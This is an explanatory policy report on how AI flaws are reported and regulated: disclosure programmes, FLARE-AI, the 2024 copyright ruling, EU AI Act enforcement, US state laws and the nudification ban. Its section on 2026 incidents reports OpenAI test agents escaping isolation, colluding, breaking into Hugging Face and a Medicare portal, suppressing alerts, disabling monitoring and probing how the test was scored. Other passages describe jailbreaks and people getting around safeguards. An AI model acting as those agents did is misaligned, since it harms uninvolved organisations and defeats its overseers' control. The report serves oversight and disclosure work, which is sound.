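People also expect AI systems to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its maker, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data. A description of an easy way to get past the filter is much more valuable. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, but most reports need to show how often a failure occurs, based on a fair sample. A researcher can make a good system look terrible by collecting only its worst answers, and a company can dismiss a sound report by citing statistics that nobody outside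 can check.

One flaw may affect many companies. Medical devices from different manufacturers shared flaws because they contained the same software, but competing AI models can share a flaw even if their makers built them separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these universal flaws. For example, the same string of seemingly random text can get several companies' chatbots to comply with a forbidden request.

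The maker can also change a model without telling anyone. Most AI models run on their makers' servers, and users often can't see which version they are using. A researcher who reports a flaw on Monday may be unable to reproduce it on Friday, either because the company fixed it or because of an unrelated update.

Repairs to AI models are also less certain. If the Jeep's gateway chip had checked its software, that route to the brakes would have been closed. Retraining an AI model can make a behaviour rarer without removing it, and the behaviour may return in a later version. Further training, even for a harmless purpose, can weaken a model's earlier safety training, according to research cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Cattell and colleagues therefore want companies to keep the data behind each accepted report and retest their models regularly.

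Some AI flaws behave like ordinary vulnerabilities. The sample report in *FLARE-AI* describes how someone recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models by combining two settings in the company's developer interface. An attack like this works reliably, and a company can stop it by restricting those settings.

### What a report has to show

Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to recommend insulin doses, and a researcher finds that it sometimes does when the user claims to be a nurse. A screenshot proves that this can happen, but the company can't tell from it whether the rate is one in ten or one in a million.

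The researcher therefore writes 200 questions about doses before testing, so that nobody can accuse them of picking the ones that worked. They ask each question in a new conversation, first claiming to be a nurse and then without that claim. After the company retrains the model, they repeat the first test.

| Test (200 questions each) | Answers that recommend a dose | Measured rate | Likely range of the true rate |
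|---|---|---|---|
| With the claim | 24 | 12% | 8–17% |
| Without the claim | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |
| With the claim, after retraining | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% |

The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which account for chance in a sample of this size but apply only to questions like the 200 in the test. The second row shows that the difference comes from the claim to be a nurse, not from the questions themselves.

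Retraining has clearly helped, but the flaw remains. If 100,000 people a month asked such questions while claiming to be nurses, the chatbot would still recommend a dose about 1,500 times. Even if a test of *n* questions produced no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.5 percent for 200 questions. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the researcher would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

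A flaw report also has to identify the system precisely. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw requires these details, but most reporting forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

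### What AI companies accept

A researcher with a good report may still have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they took from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found that:

- 40 percent offered rewards for reports;
- 16 percent had a disclosure policy but offered no rewards;
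- 8 percent gave only a contact, such as an email address;
- 36 percent, or 96 companies, had no channel that the researchers could find.

Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws, and just 5 percent accepted reports of unsafe content such as discrimination, toxic language or misinformation. Companies that build AI models did better than the rest. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8 percent had no reporting channel.

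The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model breaks its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
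| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble traditional security problems. But unsafe content accounted for 41 percent of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined. That share may be too high, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a quietly repaired data leak.

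A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy didn't mention AI. Some policies may also have changed since August 2025, when Piao and colleagues last collected policy changes, as more than 15 companies had already updated theirs that year.

The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said it could not be reproduced reliably. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

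These are decent reasons for not paying a reward, because reward programmes work best when an engineer can confirm a flaw and fix it, but they are poor reasons for not wanting to know about the problems. Measuring how often a problem occurs, as in the insulin example, largely answers the complaint about reproducibility, and a company can reduce that rate even if it can't reach zero. Eight companies, including OpenAI, took a reasonable middle course by offering a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems.

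### Proposals for a better route

Cattell and colleagues proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" in 2024. Their main concern was who decides whether something is a flaw. Under their plan, a company first publishes what its system is for and which weaknesses it does not expect to fix soon. A researcher who finds behaviour outside that description submits sample inputs and outputs. The company checks whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour falls outside the description. If it rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the company's confidential data without publishing it.

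The panel would resemble the expert board that the FDA proposed for medical devices in 2018. Organisers tried the process for AI at the DEF CON conference in 2024, with statistical reports and a panel to settle disputes.

The company writes the description, so if it promises very little, researchers will find few violations. Cattell and colleagues partly address this weakness with a rule that would add any widespread use of a system to its description, even if the company had not planned for that use.

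In March 2025, 34 authors published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three recommendations:

1. Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the report should state how often it occurs.
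2. Companies should set up reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.
3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should send each report to everyone affected and decide how long to delay publication of sensitive flaws.

The center would do for AI roughly what ICS-CERT did for medical devices, but on a larger scale, because a single jailbreak may affect a dozen companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also supports such a center and suggests that recipients subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3".

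#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 ways to report AI flaws, run or proposed by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Four each accepted reports about only one company's products. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some way of sharing reports with other organisations, though the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors. The reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

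Only one of the 12 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. This is a serious gap because possessing such images can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them, so a researcher who followed the usual advice to attach evidence could break the law.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six answers but allows up to 30. Its first three questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child abuse material is involved. The first two answers determine the later questions. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

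At the end of the form, the researcher can download the report or choose who should receive it, but the delivery system is unfinished. On 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivered reports to only "a few organizations", which they did not name. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and others had helped with the design, but that doesn't mean they accept reports through it. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for regulators, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

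Longpre and colleagues write that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software. This is fair for reports of biased or harmful answers. It seems too harsh for data leaks and similar security flaws, because many AI companies already accept reports of these through their ordinary reporting programmes.

### Losing access to the system

Researchers can usually buy the pump or car they want to study. Manufacturers sometimes threatened to sue but could not take the product back. An AI company can stop research by closing the researcher's account.

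*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that this risk may deter many researchers altogether, because they need the same accounts for their other work. Companies said they supported independent research but did not clearly explain when testing would break their rules. Enforcement was uneven, and the paper describes OpenAI's as often lax.

The Copyright Office's record includes two cases of account bans or suspensions. After an artist reported that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, the company banned him twice and changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. In the other case, a team testing jailbreaks on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated failed attempts led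 to account suspension.

The Ernie case shows why statistical evidence is hard to collect. A researcher who sends 3,000 requests for forbidden advice to prove that a flaw is rare may look like someone determined to get that advice. Researchers can avoid this problem with downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, by testing a private copy. But once a model has been downloaded, its maker can't recall or repair every copy.

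Company safe harbours give AI researchers only partial protection. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18 percent of the others. But a company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts, so they also need a promise that it will not cut them off for testing within its rules.

### The 2024 copyright decision

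Some researchers hoped copyright law would protect them. The existing exemption for security research, which grew out of work on devices and cars, might not cover studies of bias or other harmful output. In 2023 a petitioner asked the Copyright Office for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the reward platform HackerOne and a group of academics then asked for a wider exemption for all "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote that such work was valuable.

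Groups representing software companies and copyright owners objected. They said the request was too broad, that Congress and regulators should settle such questions, and that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of use.

In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded that section 1201, the ban on breaking software locks, was not what stood in the researchers' way. She considered three barriers:

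- **Accounts.** Someone who opens a new account after a ban may break the company's terms, but logging in with a valid password does not break a lock.
- **Rate limits.** A company may cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who waits before sending more is obeying the cap.
- **Safety training and filters.** These do not control access to a copyrighted work, and the system seems to process a jailbreak like any other prompt.

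An exemption would not have restored anyone's account. The Register also found no specific project that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201, and worried that an exemption might imply that similar research was illegal without one.

The NTIA, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but still supported an exemption. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract the company's hidden instructions to a model would count as bypassing a digital lock. The Librarian of Congress nevertheless adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

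The Hacking Policy Council had lost but was pleased with the reasoning, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. This makes sense, because researchers now have an official opinion that most of their methods don't violate section 1201, and unlike an exemption, it doesn't expire after three years. However, a court could disagree with the opinion, and it doesn't protect researchers from account bans or breach-of-contract claims.

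An exemption for AI trustworthiness research can be considered again in the next round, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened on 9 June 2026. Petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August, and the office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Until that round ends, there is no copyright exemption specifically for this research.

### Why developers limit testing

There are good reasons for some limits on testing. A person who hacks their own Jeep in an empty car park endangers nobody else, but many customers share an AI service's computers, so some companies forbid tests that could harm their systems. Heavy testing also costs money, and the Register warned that unauthorised use might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. Google notes that a model's design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be sensitive intellectual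 property.

Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak could also help thousands of people misuse AI models before even a partial fix is ready. The same jailbreak may work on many companies' models, and it may be that none of the companies can stop it completely. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details, but a weak argument against testing, because criminals can look for the same wording and won't report what they find.

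Companies can address most of these concerns by limiting the number of requests, requiring researchers to avoid other people's data and agreeing on a publication date. Anthropic has gone further and paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. According to Longpre and colleagues, that programme was open only to people the company had invited. Invitations make it easier to tell researchers from attackers, but they also let the company choose who examines its product.

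## 2023–2026: what regulators can do with a finding about an AI system

When an AI company ignores a report, the researcher can take it to a government, but officials may have little power to act on it. The FDA can hold up a new pump until its maker supplies security documents, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT. European officials can act once a model is on the market, and a few American states require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

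### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the EU could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

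The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in Chinese, describes its powers. The office can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model and require access to it;
- order the provider to correct a problem, or even to withdraw the model;
- fine the provider.

The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On paper, this gives the AI Office about as much power over a released model as a vehicle authority has over an approved car.

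The office has much less power before release. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Stan therefore seems to overstate the Commission's power in writing that it can evaluate models before release. A developer may choose to show the office a model early, but it does not need the office's consent to release it.

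By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic several times about Mythos, a model that members of the European Parliament considered a threat to European cybersecurity, but asking had not gotten it access to the model. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the August powers began, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

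The office soon began using its new powers. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can examine a few models closely, but it probably can't repeat every test that outsiders send in.

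#### Where an outsider's report can go

The office has opened three channels for outsiders: a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Jay Radcliffe had no such channel in 2011, when Medtronic stopped answering him.

However, a complaint has to allege that a company broke the Act, and a flaw in a model doesn't prove that. Suppose a researcher shows that, in 2 percent of attempts, a chatbot explains how to break into a computer. The provider must address cybersecurity risks, but it can reply that it has done so and that no method works perfectly. The figure is much more useful if the office has decided what rate is too high.

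The Act's definition of a "serious incident" doesn't help the researcher either. It covers events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it will usually exclude a demonstration in which nobody gets hurt. The FDA's database of injuries had the same limitation, and GAO criticised it in 2012.

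#### Requirements that an official can check

Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice or by meeting its three chapters in some other way. The FDA's guidance works similarly.

The Act has something closer to type approval for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some systems built into regulated products. Their makers will have to show that a system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment, which in some cases an outside body carries out. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. With pumps and cars the engineering knowledge came before the requirements, whereas lawmakers wrote these duties before engineers had agreed on how to check them.

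### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, called "frontier" models. The table draws on two summaries, *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade publication The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
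| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a document describing how a developer assesses and limits the most severe risks. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

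None of these laws requires a developer to wait for official approval. They penalise a company for failing to publish or report something, but they are poorly suited to making it repair a model. Outsiders can at least read in the published frameworks what each company says it does. The Illinois audits should help more, because a third party will check whether the developer does what it promised.

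These laws do little for outside researchers. Under SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. But the law limits such incidents mainly to those involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so a researcher who had measured how often a chatbot recommends insulin doses would have no incident to report. An auditor in Illinois might consider a published finding. None of the laws' main duties resembles Section 524B's requirement that device makers plan for reports from outsiders.

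### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has no equivalent of even these state laws. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Anthropic began circulating a draft AI safety bill when Congress already had a major one before it. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require model evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the existing bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

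The advocates have a good case. The draft would put the burden of proof on the government, as US car law does, but set it much higher. Few findings by an outside researcher could show an imminent catastrophe. If evaluators didn't need licences, a developer could also look for a lenient one. But a court hearing protects companies from officials who block a model for political reasons, and nobody yet knows how to license evaluators in a field this new.

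In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made broader proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants the law to require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators inside the companies. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

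David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some merit, since a large developer can pay for evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a start-up can. But it concerns who should write the rules and which companies they should cover, and doesn't show that outside testing is unnecessary. Congress could address it by exempting small developers, as New York has.

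#### One national rule or many state rules

AI developers now have a reason to want a federal law, much as carmakers wanted a single UN regulation. A company must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, and other states may set different deadlines. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

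State officials have resisted such plans for at least a year. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a provision that would have overridden state laws on AI risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Supporters wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. Section 524B also passed as part of a larger bill, so the method that created those requirements can also be used to remove others.

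Industry's interest in a common rule is weak evidence of how strict that rule would be. The carmakers in Geneva could not get a common rule without cybersecurity requirements, because Europe and Japan wanted them, but American AI companies might get one that mainly cancels state rules.

### The incidents of 2026

The case for securing pumps and cars rested largely on demonstrations, but real incidents involving AI have already happened. In these incidents, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

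#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

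In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published more details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

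This work was valuable but less independent than Miller and Valasek's work on the Jeep. Only OpenAI had the agents' records, and its experimental models were not for sale. An outside investigator in such a case needs the developer's cooperation.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only when someone told it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

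A breach with minor effects might not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, and a report to California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. When an AI agent can enter a computer in any country, the computer's owner needs the warning first.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had started investigating after the attack, which *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports he called "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, making it a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

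OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would support practical standards for the whole industry. Its reply may well be true, and it is a good argument for a general rule, since a court order would bind only OpenAI.

Much of what is publicly known about the state's case comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cited the company's report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He counted "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and complained that nobody outside OpenAI knows the extent of the problem.

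Relying on a company's own disclosures gives it a reason to withhold them, because publishing failures gives prosecutors evidence, and a developer that says nothing may escape attention. In 2016 the FDA addressed a similar problem by offering less paperwork for fast repairs. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would also reduce the advantage of silence.

#### Have these incidents led to new rules?

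By early December 2026 they had led to a lawsuit, an investigation and many proposals, but not to any new binding rule for AI developers in the United States or the EU. SB 53 was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2024, the EU had already set the date for its enforcement powers. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the same month as the attack, too soon for the attack to have been its main cause.

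Five months is a short time, though, compared with the five and a half years between WannaCry and Section 524B. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, the incidents of 2026 had victims who never agreed to take part. The companies and governments whose computers AI agents entered may campaign for a law, as hospitals did after WannaCry.

The Hugging Face attack also raises a difficulty that pumps and cars did not, because OpenAI's models did their damage during a test. A pump on an engineer's bench can't hurt a patient in another city, so it made sense for the FDA to wait until the manufacturer wanted to sell it. A regulator that only examined models before release would have been too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such a test, though the Commission might answer that a test that reaches the open internet takes place in real-world conditions.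 Amodei's proposals at least address the right stage, because they include evaluators inside the companies and a power over training.

### How the EU came to ban "nudification" apps

One binding rule on AI did follow quickly from evidence of a harmful behaviour. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent ("nudification" apps), and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Independent researchers measured the problem while politicians were debating it, so the ban is a good test of how much such measurements matter.

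#### From Grok to the law

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act intended mainly to make compliance easier for companies. It did not address nudification. In late December, Elon Musk's xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and girls, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

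The rest took about seven months:

- **8 January 2026:** Renew Europe, a centrist group in the European Parliament, asks the Commission to act against Grok under the EU's law on online platforms (MLex's *Grok prompts EU lawmakers to call for Commission action* (2026)).
- **15 January:** 57 members from several political groups call for a ban under the AI Act.
- **10–11 March:** The member states' governments add a ban to their position. The Commission confirms that existing law contains none, and Parliament's negotiators agree to include one.
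- **7 May:** Parliament and the governments reach a provisional agreement.
- **16 June:** Parliament approves the package.
- **24 July:** The EU publishes the final regulation.

The rules for cars and medical devices had each taken years.

#### Did the researchers' measurements prompt the ban?

At least two non-profit groups tried to count the images. AI Forensics, in Paris, estimated that there were at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million sexually explicit images over eleven days, and 20,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Eunews. The second group's estimate of sexually explicit images is roughly eighty times the first group's estimate per day. The groups probably counted different things, or somebody misreported a figure.

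Politicians acted before anyone had sorted this out. The signatories of the January letter based their case on how easy freely available tools made it to produce and spread such images, according to the CADE Project's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the negotiations, said a ban was something "our citizens expect". The official reasons in the final regulation include the "widespread use" of such systems and the harm to women and children, with no mention of a specific study or company.

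The measurements therefore probably did not cause the ban. Patients had needed an expert to show them that the insulin pump had a problem, but these images were appearing on a public social network, where journalists, politicians and the victims could see them. The counts made it harder to dismiss the images as isolated cases, which may have strengthened support for the ban, but the public record doesn't show that they changed anyone's vote.

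Researchers had a clearer influence after xAI responded. The company first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then restricted it in places where such images are illegal. AI Forensics tested the restrictions and found that users could get around them, and the Commission remained dissatisfied. The final regulation also deals with people who circumvent safeguards. This provision is consistent with the finding, though lawyers drafting a ban would probably have thought of circumvention anyway.

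#### Why it went so fast

The Omnibus was an unusually good bill to attach the ban to. Companies wanted it because it would postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and it had to pass before those rules took effect in August. France and Spain pressed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the Omnibus without it. The Greens/EFA group in Parliament says the ban came from its own amendment. The final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

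Lawmakers could also add a practice to the existing list of banned AI practices. The Commission was supposed to review that list every year but missed its first deadline, in August 2025 (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026).

Industry had little reason to resist. Markéta Gregorová, a member who worked on the Omnibus, said most providers already had protections and would face minimal costs (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). A rule on a flaw that every model shares, or that would be expensive to reduce, would probably not pass as easily.

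#### What counts as a violation

An app designed to undress people without their consent is plainly illegal under the new rule. The harder case is a general image generator that people misuse. According to the explanation that accompanies the European Union's regulation, a provider breaks the ban if two things are true:

1. The forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system.
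2. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The word "reproducible" makes outside testing useful, because a researcher who gets forbidden images in 40 of 200 attempts has good evidence that the outcome is reproducible. The mention of reported misuse also helps, because a company that ignores such a report is in a weaker legal position than one that never heard of the problem. Outsiders' reports about AI models rarely have this kind of legal effect.

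The explanation sets no acceptable failure rate. Safeguards should match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The provider and the authority may therefore still disagree about whether a 1 percent failure rate is low enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban but is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

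Researchers can lawfully do some of this testing with photographs of adult volunteers who agree to it, because the first part of the ban covers only images made without the person's consent. They have no equivalent option for child abuse material. The regulation allows testing of whether a system complies with the ban only where national law recognises a defence for it, so a test that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another.

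#### The first days of enforcement

The ban carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

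A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That was too early to judge the ban, but the delay may last. In June, only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, Soares found, and most of those still needed a national law before they could act. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that until such a law passed, "we are not competent to enforce the AI Act".
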